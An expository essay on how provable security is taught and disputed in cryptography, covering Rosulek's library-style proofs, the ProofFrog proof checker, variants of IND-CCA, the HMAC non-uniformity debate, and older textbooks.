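One exercise shows how this definition can correct an intuition. Alice notices that the all-zeros key leaves her message unencrypted, so she excludes that key. This weakens the scheme, because a message now never encrypts to itself, and anyone who sees a ciphertext can rule out one possible message. The German Enigma machine never encrypted a letter to itself either, which helped the Allies break it.

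To break a scheme, a student writes a program that behaves differently with the two libraries. For example, if the line that picks K is moved out of the subroutine, every call uses the same key. Slides for the American University of Beirut's *Applied Cryptography* course give a calling program that encrypts two random messages M₁ and M₂ and checks whether C₁ ⊕ C₂ equals M₁ ⊕ M₂. This is always true with the reused key, because the key cancels, but true with probability 1/2ⁿ when the ciphertexts are random.

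### Why Rosulek chose libraries

Rosulek thinks students find cryptography hard more because of its abstraction than its mathematics. In an algorithms course, a teacher can run a sorting method on a list and let students watch it work. Running an encryption scheme on an example shows what it does but not why it is secure. If the scheme works well, its output looks like junk, so students don't learn much from seeing it.

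Rosulek finds that students also struggle with the usual way of writing reductions, which requires them to build one adversary around another that they know nothing about. With libraries, the security of a component becomes a rule for rewriting code that lets us replace either of the component's two libraries with the other wherever a program uses it. To prove a scheme secure, the student starts with one of the scheme's libraries and rewrites it in small steps until it becomes the other. Most steps are ordinary programming operations, such as moving a few lines into a subroutine or changing a variable that nothing uses.

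The substitution rule has a short proof. Write P ◊ L for a program P linked to a library L. Suppose no program can distinguish L₁ from L₂, and let L\* be a library that calls one of them. An adversary A calling L\* ◊ L₁ is the same as the compound program A ◊ L\* calling L₁. By assumption, this compound program can't distinguish L₁ from L₂, so A can't distinguish L\* ◊ L₁ from L\* ◊ L₂. Rosulek calls this the chaining lemma. When the security is only computational, L\* must also be efficient.

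The compound program A ◊ L\* is the adversary that a student of Katz and Lindell would have had to construct, so the proof still contains a reduction. Rosulek proves once that wrapping an adversary this way works, and students then use the result without thinking about the adversary. I think this helps beginners, although the evidence is Rosulek's classroom experience, not a comparison of students taught in different ways. A student who later reads research papers will still have to learn to write reductions explicitly.

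Rosulek credits Shoup with first proposing proofs of this kind and Bellare and Rogaway with developing them further. He simplifies their style by removing the separate steps that start and finish a game.

### One proof in both notations

The one-time pad needs a key as long as the message. The first scheme in Katz and Lindell's series, G(s) ⊕ m, avoids this by using G to stretch an n-bit key s to the message's length of L bits. A 128-bit key is then enough for a million-bit message. We want to show that an eavesdropper who sees one ciphertext can't tell which of two messages it contains.

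Boneh and Shoup's method uses two games. In Game 0, the real game, the challenger flips a coin b and the adversary A submits two messages, m₀ and m₁. The challenger then picks a random seed s, sets r = G(s), and returns r ⊕ m_b. Let p₀ be the probability that A guesses b. Game 1 is the same except that r is a truly random L-bit string. The ciphertext is now a one-time pad encryption, so its distribution is the same for both messages. A therefore guesses correctly with probability exactly 1/2.

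We still need to show that p₀ is close to 1/2. We construct a distinguisher B that receives a string r and must determine whether it came from G. B runs A, tosses the coin b, answers A's two messages with r ⊕ m_b, and outputs 1 if A guesses correctly. If r came from G, A is playing Game 0 and B outputs 1 with probability p₀. If r is random, A is playing Game 1 and B outputs 1 with probability 1/2. B's advantage against the generator is therefore |p₀ − 1/2|. A's advantage in the two-experiment form is twice this.

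In Rosulek's notation, we start with a library whose subroutine takes m₀ and m₁ and returns an encryption of m₀. We want to turn it into the library that encrypts m₁.

1. Move the lines that pick s and compute G(s) into a separate library. This changes nothing that a caller can see.
2. Replace that library with one that returns L random bits. The definition of a pseudorandom generator allows this.
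3. Move the code back. The subroutine now encrypts m₀ with a one-time pad.
4. Replace m₀ with m₁. The one-time pad hides the message perfectly, so again no caller can notice.
5. Repeat the first three steps in reverse to bring G back. The subroutine now returns G(s) ⊕ m₁.

The chain of small changes is a hybrid argument, like Goldreich's, with every intermediate stage written out as a program. The important step in both proofs is the one that replaces the generator's output with random bits:

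| | Boneh and Shoup | Rosulek |
|---|---|---|
| Before | The challenger picks a random seed s, sets r = G(s), and sends r ⊕ m_b | s ← {0,1}ⁿ; r := G(s); return r ⊕ m₀ |
| After | The challenger picks a random L-bit string r and sends r ⊕ m_b | r ← {0,1}ᴸ; return r ⊕ m₀ |
| Why it is allowed | If A's success changed, B could tell G from random | The security of G gives a rule for rewriting the code |
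| Times used | Once | Twice, the second time in reverse |

Both methods give the same bound. If no feasible program has an advantage above 2⁻⁸⁰ against the generator, no adversary of about the same speed has an advantage above 2⁻⁷⁹ against the encryption scheme. Boneh and Shoup get the factor of two by converting from the coin version of the game to the two experiments, and Rosulek gets it by using the rule twice. This comparison is for a program that calls the encryption subroutine once. Rosulek's libraries also allow many calls, each with a new seed, and the generator's definition must then cover many outputs.

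If we only want to show that the ciphertext looks random, we can stop sooner. After the third step the subroutine returns r ⊕ m₀ for a random r, which is a random string, so one use of the rule is enough. The new edition mostly uses this "random junk" property as its standard of security. This is a stronger requirement than hiding the message, since a scheme that adds a zero to the end of every ciphertext can hide messages even though its ciphertexts don't look random.

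### What fits badly into two libraries

In a forgery attack, the adversary tries to produce a valid tag, which is not naturally described as telling two programs apart. To define security in those terms, Rosulek gives both libraries a subroutine that checks tags. One library checks them with the secret key, while the other accepts only tags it has issued. A program can distinguish the libraries only by submitting a valid tag that it did not get from the library, which is a forgery. The definition works, but Boneh and Shoup can simply say that the adversary wins if it forges a tag.

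Collision resistance was harder to define. A collision is a pair of different inputs for which a hash function gives the same output. Because the function condenses long inputs into short outputs, collisions must exist, and some program has one written into its code even if nobody knows how to find that program. Such a program could always distinguish a library that actually checks for collisions from one that always answers "no". In 2019 Rosulek replaced a definition he called impenetrable with one that includes an explicit salt, a random value that the library picks first and the hash function takes along with the input. A program can't contain a collision prepared in advance for every possible salt. In the 2021 preface he still doubted that he had found a version that was easy to use or interpret.

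The software analogy can also mislead. Real programs leak information through channels outside their interface, such as how long a subroutine takes to run. Rosulek warns students that the libraries in the book have no such channels. The new edition adds a list of things the adversary in the one-time pad example can't observe, including memory access and power consumption.

### The 2026 edition

Rosulek's 2021 draft had 286 pages, and he could teach nearly all of it in a ten-week term. MIT Press published the 704-page new edition on 6 January 2026. Rosulek had announced that he had rewritten the book from scratch, that many changes were incompatible with the old version, and that he would soon abandon the old PDF. A course in Beirut already requires the new edition.

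In the 2021 preface, Rosulek listed topics described as shamefully missing, including secure messaging, random oracles and post-quantum cryptography. The new table of contents has chapters on all three and on zero-knowledge proofs. Rosulek now introduces concrete security before asymptotic security, and covers message authentication codes as part of the defence against chosen-ciphertext attacks rather than in their own chapter. Left-or-right definitions, in which the adversary supplies two messages, are in an optional section that compares them with real-or-random definitions.

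There is also a web version, for which Rosulek planned interactive visualisations of the proofs. In the 2017 preface, he describes earlier slides that let a student step backwards and forwards through a proof, seeing only the current library with the latest change highlighted.

### Checking textbook proofs by machine

If each step of a proof is a small change to a program, a computer should be able to check it. Earlier proof assistants for cryptography, such as EasyCrypt, are hard to learn. ProofFrog is a newer tool for introductory proofs. According to its guide, proofs strictly follow the style of Rosulek's book, and many of the tool's examples come from there.

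A ProofFrog user writes the definitions, the scheme and the sequence of games in a language resembling C or Java. To check that two neighbouring games are equivalent, ProofFrog applies about 82 kinds of automatic transformation to both, such as removing a variable used only once or cancelling two identical terms in an exclusive-or (Stebila 2026, *ProofFrog EasyCrypt*). It accepts the step if the two programs end up identical. For a step that relies on an assumption, the user supplies the reduction, and ProofFrog checks that it connects the two games.

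If the simplified programs differ, ProofFrog rejects the step, and the user can't override it. A rejection doesn't prove that the step is wrong, since the tool may lack the transformation needed to show that the two programs are equivalent. In May 2026 ProofFrog also could not yet calculate a numerical bound. It could check each replacement in the generator proof above, but a person would have to work out the factor of two. And it can't check whether a definition describes the right attack, which is where the smart-card proofs went wrong.

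Stebila has also used ProofFrog beyond the textbook, on a draft internet standard with four ways of combining two key-exchange components. Each combination is meant to remain secure as long as either component does. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote most of the 44 proofs, starting from similar examples, and the project took about 20 hours, including extensions to the tool. Stebila also discovered that, for one variant of two of the combinations, he could prove only in the random-oracle model that the shared key is tied to the ciphertext and public key.

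Anyone who accepts these proofs has to trust all of ProofFrog's code, because an error in one transformation could make it accept a false step. Claude also wrote most of the recent additions to the tool, with human guidance, so the same AI produced many of the proofs and part of the program that checks them. Stebila is therefore building an exporter that translates ProofFrog proofs into EasyCrypt, a separate tool that checks them again.

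By May 2026, the exporter had translated seven basic proofs into EasyCrypt, including the security of the one-time pad. Another shows how to turn a generator that doubles the length of its seed into one that triples it. That proof has 54 lines in ProofFrog, while the EasyCrypt version has 1,662 lines and 74 lemmas. The EasyCrypt version does state a numerical bound, twice the one assumed for the original generator. But the assumption covers every adversary without limiting its running time, so a reader still has to check that the reductions are efficient. Of the 82 transformations, 51 had no method of translation yet, many of them for random functions and random oracles.

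Teachers at Eindhoven and Erlangen-Nuremberg were trying ProofFrog in their classes that spring. Stebila planned to use their feedback to prepare a package for other instructors, and to add examples of attacks, which the book treats as half of what a student has to learn.

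## Where taught definitions conflicted or were disputed

The proof-checking tool ProofFrog checks a proof against whatever definition its user types in. If two authors write the same definition slightly differently, a scheme may satisfy one version and fail the other, and the tool will not detect the difference. Authors wrote such differing definitions of chosen-ciphertext security, which Katz and Lindell now treat as a normal goal for encryption. In a later dispute over HMAC, a widely used message authentication code, cryptographers agreed on the wording of a theorem but disagreed about what it guaranteed.

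### Four ways to write one rule

In the chosen-ciphertext game for public-key encryption, the adversary may ask for decryptions both before it chooses its two messages and after it receives the challenge. The one restriction needed is that it can't have the challenge itself decrypted, because it would then always win and no scheme could be secure.

Bellare, Hofheinz and Kiltz (2009) pointed out in *Subtleties in the Definition of IND-CCA* that authors had written this restriction in several ways, all under the name IND-CCA. The versions differ in when the restriction applies and in how the definition enforces it.

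The ban on asking for the challenge's decryption can start when the adversary receives the challenge, or it can cover the whole game. These versions differ because an adversary can ask for the decryption of some string early on, and the challenger may later produce that same string as the challenge.

A definition can enforce the ban with a penalty, so that an adversary that violates the ban loses the game even if its guess is right. Or it can exclude offenders by considering only adversaries that have no chance of violating the ban.

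| Version | When the adversary may not ask about the challenge | What happens to an offender |
|---|---|---|
| Late penalty | After receiving it | It loses that game |
| Late exclusion | After receiving it | The definition ignores it |
| Full penalty | At any time | It loses that game |
| Full exclusion | At any time | The definition ignores it |

The two late versions are equivalent. An adversary that already has the challenge can compare each question with it and leave out the forbidden one, so it can always avoid the penalty.

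A contrived scheme shows that the full versions are weaker. It is built from a public-key scheme that is secure under the late ban and a one-way permutation f.

1. The receiver picks a random message s, keeps it secret, and publishes f(s) as part of the public key.
2. To encrypt a message m, the sender computes f(m). If this equals f(s), the ciphertext is the single bit 1. Otherwise it is 0 followed by an ordinary encryption of m.
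3. The receiver decrypts the ciphertext 1 to s, and everything else in the ordinary way.

Decryption always works, and nobody can compute s from the public key. But an adversary can ask for the decryption of 1 before the challenge and learn s. It then submits s and some other message. If the challenge ciphertext is 1, the challenger encrypted s; otherwise it encrypted the other message.

Under the late ban, this attack is legal and always succeeds. Under the full penalty, the adversary loses whenever the challenger encrypts s, because the adversary has already asked about that ciphertext. It therefore wins only half the time, so its advantage is zero. Full exclusion does not consider this adversary. An adversary cannot find s without asking about the ciphertext 1 in advance, so no other attack does better, and the scheme is secure under both full versions.

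A small change to the scheme separates the full versions. Suppose the encryption of s is now 1 followed by n random bits, and the receiver decrypts every such string to s. The adversary asks for the decryption of 1 followed by n zeros, learns s, and attacks as before. The challenge matches this earlier query with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ, so the penalty almost never applies and the attack nearly always works. But full exclusion still disqualifies the adversary, because a match is possible. The scheme is therefore secure under full exclusion and insecure under the other three versions.

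Nobody would build either scheme, but they matter because cryptographers combine theorems from different papers. If one author proves a scheme secure under full exclusion, and another proves that a protocol is safe with any scheme that is secure under the late ban, the two results can't be combined, although both papers use the term IND-CCA. The field already had separate names for the larger difference between CCA1, a weaker attack in which all decryptions must come before the challenge, and CCA2, which also allows them afterwards, but it had none for the four versions of CCA2.

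More recent teaching texts mostly seem to use the late ban. *On the Semantic Security of NTRU* (2025), which includes an introduction to cryptography, states the restriction only after the adversary has received its challenge. In *Quantum Security of Cryptographic Primitives* (2017), the decryption procedure returns an error symbol when the adversary submits the challenge, which has the same effect. The LibreTexts edition of Rosulek's textbook allows the decryption of any ciphertext that the challenger did not produce. All three texts use the strongest of the four versions, though three is a small sample.

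### Why key encapsulation avoids the problem

Public-key encryption is slow, so people mostly use it to send a short random key and then encrypt the message with a shared-key scheme. A key-encapsulation mechanism handles only the sending of the key. The sender uses the public key to generate a random key K and a ciphertext from which the receiver can recover K. In the security game, the adversary receives such a ciphertext together with either K or an unrelated random key, and must say which key it was given. Bellare and colleagues showed that all four versions of the definition are equivalent for key encapsulation.

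In the odd scheme, the adversary uses an early decryption to choose its messages. With key encapsulation it chooses no messages, so it has nothing to decide before the challenge arrives and can save all its questions until then, leaving out any that match the challenge. Under the late ban, unlike the full versions, the adversary may still ask early about a ciphertext that later turns out to be the challenge.

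If an adversary could predict the challenge like this with a non-negligible probability p, some ciphertexts must come up often. Anyone can run the public encapsulation procedure and hope to produce the challenge ciphertext along with its key. If a single ciphertext comes up with probability p, two independent runs both produce it with probability p². An adversary that produces the challenge ciphertext can compare the key it generated with the key it received. This attack needs no decryptions, so it works under all four versions. A mechanism that is secure under any of them must therefore have unpredictable ciphertexts, so the early question almost never helps.

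### Choosing a weaker definition on purpose

Luca Trevisan, a theoretical computer scientist, knowingly taught a weaker form of chosen-ciphertext security in his 2009 Berkeley lecture notes because it is easier to reason about. In his definition, the two messages are fixed before the attack begins, and the adversary has to tell their encryptions apart. This removes a stage from the security game and makes proofs shorter.

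If a definition of security fixes the two messages before the receiver generates the keys, an insecure scheme can meet it. For example, a public-key scheme might encrypt everything properly except its own public key, which it sends in the clear. Messages fixed in advance are unlikely to include that key, so the scheme is secure under this definition. But an adversary that chooses its messages after seeing the public key can break the scheme immediately by choosing the key as one of them.

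This may be a sensible tradeoff for a first course. Students who meet the stronger definition later have only one stage to add, provided the teacher has told them it is missing. Trevisan's choice is a different kind of disagreement from the one over IND-CCA, where people wrote four versions thinking they were all the same definition.

Badertscher, Maurer and colleagues (2020) argue that a definition should be as weak as its application allows, because unnecessary strength may lead to slower schemes or require stronger assumptions. They were still comparing chosen-ciphertext definitions eleven years after the four versions came to light. Katz and Lindell had wanted a definition good enough for every possible application. That approach is safer when nobody knows how a program will be used, but Badertscher and colleagues have the better argument when the application is known.

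### The HMAC theorem

HMAC turns a hash function into a message authentication code. Much internet software relies on it, including implementations of TLS and SSH. A hash function such as MD5 or SHA-1 processes a message one block at a time with a compression function h. The function h takes a c-bit state and a 512-bit block and returns a new c-bit state, where c is 128 for MD5 and 160 for SHA-1.

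Proofs about HMAC usually begin with NMAC, a close relative that has two secret keys. The sender starts with one key as the state and applies h to each block of the message in turn. The sender then applies h once more, with the other key as the state and the result as the block, to produce the tag.

The original proof assumed that nobody could find two messages with the same inner result. Later attacks on MD5 and SHA-1 refuted this assumption, although they did not break HMAC. Bellare (2006), in *New Proofs for NMAC and HMAC*, recovered a proof by assuming only that h is a pseudorandom function. For every adversary A that asks for the tags of q messages of at most m blocks, there are adversaries A₁ and A₂ against h such that

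Adv(A) ≤ Adv(A₁) + q²m · Adv(A₂) + q²/2ᶜ⁺¹

This slightly simplifies the theorem. Because the outer step uses a pseudorandom function, the tags look random unless two of the q messages have the same inner result. A successful attacker must therefore tend to produce such a pair. Bellare obtains the pair in two ways and shows how to turn it into an attack on h.

- A₂ can run A and pick two of its messages at random. Anyone who has A can then write A₂, but A₂ takes as long to run as A does.
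- The chance that a random pair collides is an average over all the pairs that A might produce. At least one particular pair must do as well as the average. We can write that pair into A₂'s program, and A₂ then never has to run A. It finishes after roughly m evaluations of h.

Bellare calls the second method coin-fixing. It proves that a fast A₂ exists but doesn't show how to find the pair of messages built into it. Cryptographers often loosely call an adversary like A₂ non-uniform, because it relies on advice that perhaps nobody can compute.

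To get a number from the theorem, we need to estimate how well anyone can attack h. In 2006 Bellare assumed that the best attack was to try keys one by one, which gives an adversary with time for t evaluations of h an advantage of at most t/2ᶜ. Coin-fixing reduces t to about m, so the bound stays below 1 up to about 2^(c/2)/m messages. For messages of up to 2²⁰ blocks, or 64 megabytes, this is 2⁴⁴ messages with MD5 and 2⁶⁰ with SHA-1.

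### The missing attack

*Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) explains what was wrong with this estimate. A₂ may contain advice that nobody can find, so the assumption about h has to cover every attack that uses such advice. Some of these attacks are far better than trying keys.

For any given block, the fifth bit of h's output is 1 under about half of all keys, but the share will not be exactly half. Let y₀ be the block for which it is largest. An adversary with y₀ hard-coded queries y₀ and outputs the guess h if the fifth bit is 1. If h behaves like a random function, chance variation alone gives this adversary an advantage of around 2^(−c/2) or better. For MD5 that is about 2⁻⁶⁴, while trying a single key gives only about 2⁻¹²⁸.

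Finding y₀ by brute force would mean testing every key on each of 2⁵¹² blocks. But the definition measures only how long a program runs. The cryptographer Bernstein explained in a short talk, *The HMAC brawl* (2012), that the definition takes the maximum over all fast algorithms, not just the ones we know, and does not count the time spent finding an algorithm.

If we replace the old estimate in the theorem with 2^(−c/2), the guarantee holds only up to about 2^(c/4)/√m messages. The table compares this with other readings of the theorem, again for messages of 2²⁰ blocks. The last row comes from Bellare's formula for the best known attack.

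| | MD5 | SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bellare's estimate in 2006 (coin-fixing, trying keys) | 2⁴⁴ | 2⁶⁰ |
| Coin-fixing, with the attack that uses y₀ | 2²² | 2³⁰ |
| Running the attacker, trying keys | 2³⁶ | about 2⁴⁷ |
| Messages needed for the best known attack | 2⁵⁴ | 2⁷⁰ |

Coin-fixing guarantees nothing beyond 2²² messages, which is only about four million, though this does not mean that anyone can break NMAC after that many. The third row is more useful in practice because somebody could write every algorithm in it. Bellare's 2006 proofs contained this version of the argument, but his theorems stated only the coin-fixing version because it seemed to give better numbers.

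### Flaw or convention

On 19 February 2012, Koblitz and Menezes posted a draft of *Another look at HMAC* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2013), in which they wrote that Bellare's proof had a "fundamental flaw". According to Bernstein's slides, Bellare objected to the word "flaw". Yehuda Lindell replied that there was no flaw at all, because the proof was in the non-uniform model, "which they appear to not be familiar with". Jonathan Katz said he shared other researchers' concern about Menezes's upcoming invited talk on this line of work at Eurocrypt, a leading conference. By 17 March, Koblitz and Menezes had changed their wording to a "fundamental defect from a practice-oriented standpoint" in Bellare's result.

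Lindell was right that every step of the proof is valid and that the adversary A₂ exists, but Koblitz and Menezes were right about the estimate, which was the part of the paper that an engineer would use. In the 2014 version, Bellare accepts that his conjectures had been too optimistic. He states both forms of each theorem and bases his estimates on the form in which A₂ runs the attacker. He writes that it is not clear what to assume about h when attacks may contain advice that no one can find.

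Koblitz and Menezes also made a mistake. Pietrzak (2013), in *A Closer Look at HMAC*, showed that their claimed improvement on Bellare's bound was wrong. He proved a bound for NMAC without coin-fixing and gave a matching attack, so nobody can improve the bound substantially. Koblitz and Menezes (2013), in *Another Look at Security Theorems for 1-Key Nested MACs*, proved their own theorem about HMAC without unfindable advice, then explained why the theorem was of doubtful value for judging real-world security.

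The convention came from complexity theory, where it does little harm. An advantage of 2^(−c/2) is negligible as c grows, just as 2⁻ᶜ is, so an asymptotic theorem is the same with or without the y₀ attack. Goldreich's proof that indistinguishable encryptions are semantically secure also builds unfindable information into a circuit. In concrete security, however, halving the exponent can make a good guarantee useless.

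Cryptographers also had a standard reason for not worrying about the use of non-uniform adversaries in proofs. Koblitz and Menezes quote Goldwasser and Bellare's lecture notes, which teach that a proof against these adversaries is a better result because they are stronger. The conclusion is stronger, since the scheme resists more attackers, but the theorem also has to assume that the underlying component resists more attackers. As a result, neither the uniform nor the non-uniform theorem implies the other. Experience with real attacks does little to test the stronger assumption, since nobody can run an attack that depends on advice nobody can find.

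The same problem affects the numerical conjectures in Bellare and Rogaway's notes, which Bernstein quotes. The notes suggest that no adversary that makes one query and runs for the time of one encryption has an advantage much above 2⁻¹²⁸ against AES. If AES behaves like a random collection of permutations, a program with the right 16-byte block built in would have an advantage of around 2⁻⁶⁴. The notes count a program's length toward its running time, but that rules out only large tables, not 16 bytes. The conjecture is therefore almost certainly false as a statement about all adversaries, though it may still be a good guess about the attacks that people will discover.

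Koblitz and Menezes (2012), in *Another look at non-uniformity*, went further and argued that practice-oriented proofs should not use the non-uniform model. That seems too strong, because a theorem can state both forms, as Bellare's later ones do, without losing anything. Their narrower point has held up. Bellare wrote in an email they quote that he had no idea anyone unfamiliar with the convention would read his paper. HMAC's users include many engineers who never took a course in complexity theory, and the 2006 estimate shows that even an expert who knew the convention could overlook what it implied.

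### Attacks that the definitions leave out

The HMAC paper belongs to a series that Koblitz and Menezes began in 2004. On their website, *Another Look at Provable Security*, they invoke Kuhn, call provable security one of the dominant paradigms in cryptography, and say they want people to treat it more sceptically. They do not reject proofs, which they say make authors more precise and rule out some kinds of attack, so people can concentrate on testing for others.

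Their most serious charge is that definitions have repeatedly left out what real attackers do. The standard definition of a secure signature, which dates from 1984, requires that nobody can forge a signature that is valid under Alice's public key. It does not prevent Bob from taking Alice's genuine signature and constructing his own key pair under which the same signature is valid.

Nobody would have had a reason to do this with a handwritten signature, but they might in an online lottery where people enter by signing their chosen numbers. After the draw, Bob could construct a key that fits Alice's winning entry, have it certified, and claim the prize before she does. Some, but not all, schemes that meet the 1984 definition allow this. In 2015 researchers found an attack of this kind on a draft protocol for Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates to websites. The attack would have let someone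 obtain a valid certificate for any site, but the designers fixed the protocol before anyone used it.

Another case is the chosen-plaintext game, in which the adversary submits whole messages. A smart card may instead encrypt a long message one block at a time, returning each block before it receives the next. Cipher block chaining, a common method of encryption, is secure in the ordinary game but not when the adversary can choose each message block after seeing the previous ciphertext block. The sender combines each message block with the previous ciphertext block before applying the cipher, so this adversary can make the cipher receive any input it likes. It can then test a guess about an earlier message by recreating the input that the guess implies and checking whether the output matches.

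TLS and its predecessor SSL were twice proved secure under assumptions that real implementations did not meet. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that the protocols' way of combining encryption and authentication was secure, and he assured users that current implementations were safe. His model left out the padding that real implementations add to messages, and in 2003 other researchers recovered plaintext with a padding-oracle attack. A 2006 revision removed most of the timing difference between rejecting a message for wrong padding and rejecting it for a wrong authentication tag. In 2011 another group proved the revised method secure on the assumption that an attacker cannot tell why decryption failed. Two years later, one member of that group and a colleague published an attack that used the small remaining timing difference.

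These examples show that meeting a standard definition does not make a scheme safe for every use, but they do not all count against the definitions in the same way. The lottery attack works because the scheme lacks a property that the 1984 definition does not require, and designers can add that property when they need it. The TLS proofs described a simpler protocol than the one people were running. Krawczyk could have avoided this problem by claiming less, as the 2011 group did when they warned that their proof might not apply if errors were distinguishable.

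In *Another look at security definitions*, Koblitz and Menezes add that there has been surprising uncertainty about which definitions are right. They cite the four versions of IND-CCA and quote a warning from Bellare and his colleagues that "subtle foundational issues exist with notions that are supposedly well-established and unambiguous". The warning is fair, but the example is weaker than the lottery. All four versions forbid the same ordinary attacks and differ only on schemes constructed to separate them. No cryptographer in that discussion doubted that an adversary should be able to request decryptions.

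### Goldreich's reply

In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, Goldreich (2006) responds to an earlier article by Koblitz and Menezes, so he does not discuss HMAC. He calls their claims "utterly wrong" and their position reactionary, but he also makes several separate arguments.

Goldreich says that cryptography since the early 1980s differs from earlier work in what people prove, not in the fact that they prove things. Earlier designers also proved theorems, for example that nobody could recover the key, and attackers then broke the schemes. He finds it amazing that anyone blames the proofs for this when the definitions were at fault. This is a good answer to people who conclude from broken schemes that proofs are worthless, but it doesn't answer the charge that current definitions have gaps too. He says it is evident that the definitions of zero-knowledge and secure protocols cover all reasonable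 security concerns, but the lottery attack suggests that experts can be wrong about this for decades. His preferred method, comparing a scheme with an ideal system, does not always prevent such mistakes. Koblitz and Menezes list a definition of signatures built on that method among those in which later researchers found faults.

Koblitz and Menezes had reasoned that certain methods were probably safe in practice because experts could produce only contrived counterexamples to them. Goldreich replies that a contrived example often shows a conceptual problem more clearly than a realistic one, and that researchers may never have looked for a realistic one. He adds that people once regarded unrestricted chosen-ciphertext attacks as contrived, until such attacks harmed real systems. Goldreich's argument is stronger. The scheme that encrypts its secret message as a single bit is very contrived,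 yet it settles whether the late penalty and the full penalty are the same definition. It is almost no evidence, however, of how likely a real scheme is to fail.

Goldreich also objects that Koblitz and Menezes are sometimes willing to believe a scheme is secure because a slightly more complicated version has been proved secure. He asks how they can know that a detail doesn't matter when the only known proof relies on it. His 2004 book had already given an example, in which trapdoor permutations that worked for encryption turned out not to be enough for oblivious transfer.

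One of Koblitz and Menezes's own cases also supports him. In 2009 Lindell proved the security of a method for two Bluetooth devices to agree on a key. Each device sends the other a point on a curve, which has two coordinates, and the owner checks that both devices display the same six-digit code. The code depended on both coordinates of each point in Lindell's version, but only on the first in the Bluetooth standard. Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann showed that an attacker could change both second coordinates to zero without affecting the code. There was then a 25 percent chance that both devices would end up with a key the attacker knew. Koblitz and Menezes present this as a warning about provable security, but it is equally a warning about treating two similar protocols as the same.

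Goldreich says that errors in proofs are regrettable but normal in science, and that people should respond by applying the method more carefully. Koblitz and Menezes later compiled a table of ten flawed proofs for schemes of practical importance, seven of which had appeared at the two leading conferences. An error in one of them, for the RSA padding method OAEP, went unnoticed for seven years. Koblitz and Menezes blame publication pressure and conference deadlines, under which reviewers seldom read the proofs in the appendix. Goldreich is right that these errors don't discredit rigorous analysis as a method. But his answer is little use to an engineer deciding whether to trust a proof published last year, who has to consider how often published proofs are wrong and how long it takes for other people to read them.

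He comes closest to his critics on polynomial time. He calls considering only polynomial-time adversaries a convenient convention that some people have turned into a fetish, and says a more exact theory would keep track of the numbers. He admits that most texts contribute to the misunderstanding by mentioning only the convention, and advises wise readers to look beyond the literal meaning. The HMAC estimate suggests this is harder than he implies, since Bellare had done more than almost anyone to put numbers into cryptographic theorems.

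Goldreich is stricter about random oracles than Koblitz and Menezes. He considers a random-oracle proof a good sanity check but no evidence that a scheme is secure with a real hash function. He would rather abolish the model because so many people mistake the check for a guarantee. Koblitz and Menezes regard it as much less risky than some other idealisations, including the one that treats points on a curve as abstract objects without coordinates, as Lindell's proof did. Goldreich's view is logically defensible, since a hash function is not random and no general theorem extends random-oracle proofs to real hash functions. Koblitz and Menezes rely on the model's track record, which is a reasonable guide for an engineer who has no other proof. Katz and Lindell gave the model its more prominent place in 2014, two years after Goldreich revised his essay without changing his recommendation.

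## How far cryptography's textbooks fit Kuhn's account

The people who argued over chosen-ciphertext security and HMAC knew the definitions well. But many students in the 1990s could finish a cryptography course without learning them, because one of the most popular textbooks treated them as a research topic.

### Textbooks without a definition of secure encryption

Stinson (1995), in *Cryptography*, begins by formally defining a cryptosystem as a set of possible messages, a set of possible ciphertexts, a set of keys, and, for each key K, an encryption rule e_K and a decryption rule d_K, with d_K(e_K(x)) = x for every message x. The definition includes no security requirement. Because e_K is an ordinary function, encryption is deterministic, so every such cryptosystem fails the chosen-plaintext game.

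Stinson covers one exact definition of secrecy in chapter 2, Claude Shannon's perfect secrecy, which requires that a ciphertext reveal nothing about the message even to someone with unlimited computing time. DES and RSA can't meet that standard, and Stinson presents them alongside attacks on them. Indistinguishable distributions and probabilistic encryption, the ideas of 1982, don't appear until chapter 12, in a final part on "research-oriented topics". Stinson suggests that a first course cover chapter 1 and parts of chapters 2 to 5, and that a second add material from chapters 6 to 9, so a student could take both without reaching probabilistic encryption. The index entries for "adversary" all refer to one page, 258.

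Stinson knew the people promoting the newer approach, since he thanks Bellare and Rogaway in the preface. But he was writing for departments of mathematics, computer science and electrical engineering, and the book suited them. A reviewer for the Mathematical Association of America recalled that it quickly became a mainstay of the cryptography courses then starting up around the world. Later editions gradually added the newer ideas. The bookseller Schweitzer Online lists the semantic security of RSA and the random-oracle model among the highlights of the second edition. *Cryptography Theory and Practice, Third Edition* (Stinson, 2006), which came out in November 2005, still starts with chapters on classical ciphers, Shannon's theory and block ciphers.

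Other authors were less careful. Gasarch (2005), introducing Katz's joint review of four cryptography books in *The Book Review Column*, named the two most common faults as a lack of rigour and being a number theory text in disguise. Gasarch himself reviewed Robert Lewand's *Cryptological Mathematics*, which states that RSA is as secure as factoring is hard. Anyone who can factor can break RSA, but Lewand's claim needs the converse, that anyone who can break RSA can factor, and nobody has proved that. Even a reviewer in the column, Nick Papanikolaou, wrongly explained the perfect secrecy of the one-time pad by saying that an enemy learns nothing about the key from the ciphertext. If the enemy knows that the message is one of two possibilities, the ciphertext leaves only two possible keys. The one-time pad hides the message but not necessarily the key, a distinction that a student of Katz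 and Lindell would have learned in the first chapter.

### What teachers assigned

Teachers who wanted to teach the newer definitions had to put together their own materials. In 1997 a course in San Diego used Michael Luby's book and Goldreich's unpublished manuscript. Katz used Stinson's book as the main reference at Maryland in 2002, five years before he and Lindell published theirs. His *Textbooks and Suggested Readings* includes twenty research papers from 1976 to 2002 in addition to the free notes.

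MIT's graduate course ordered its topics differently from Goldreich's. MIT's *Cryptography and Cryptanalysis Lecture notes* (2001) defines secure public-key encryption in lecture 2 and covers one-way functions in lecture 10. In lectures 3 to 8, the class worked through Goldwasser and Micali's definition (which the course called GM security), their assumption, their scheme and the proof that GM security is equivalent to semantic security.

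Their scheme encrypts one bit at a time. The public key is a number N, the product of two secret primes, and a suitable number z that is not a square modulo N. To encrypt a 0, the sender picks a random r that shares no factor with N and sends the remainder of r² on division by N. To encrypt a 1, the sender sends the remainder of zr² instead. With N = 21 and z = 5, a 0 becomes 1, 4 or 16, and a 1 becomes 5, 17 or 20. The receiver knows that 21 = 3 × 7 and divides the ciphertext by 3. If the remainder is 1, the bit is 0, and if the remainder is 2, the bit is 1. They assume that when N is large, nobody can tell the two groups apart without the factors.

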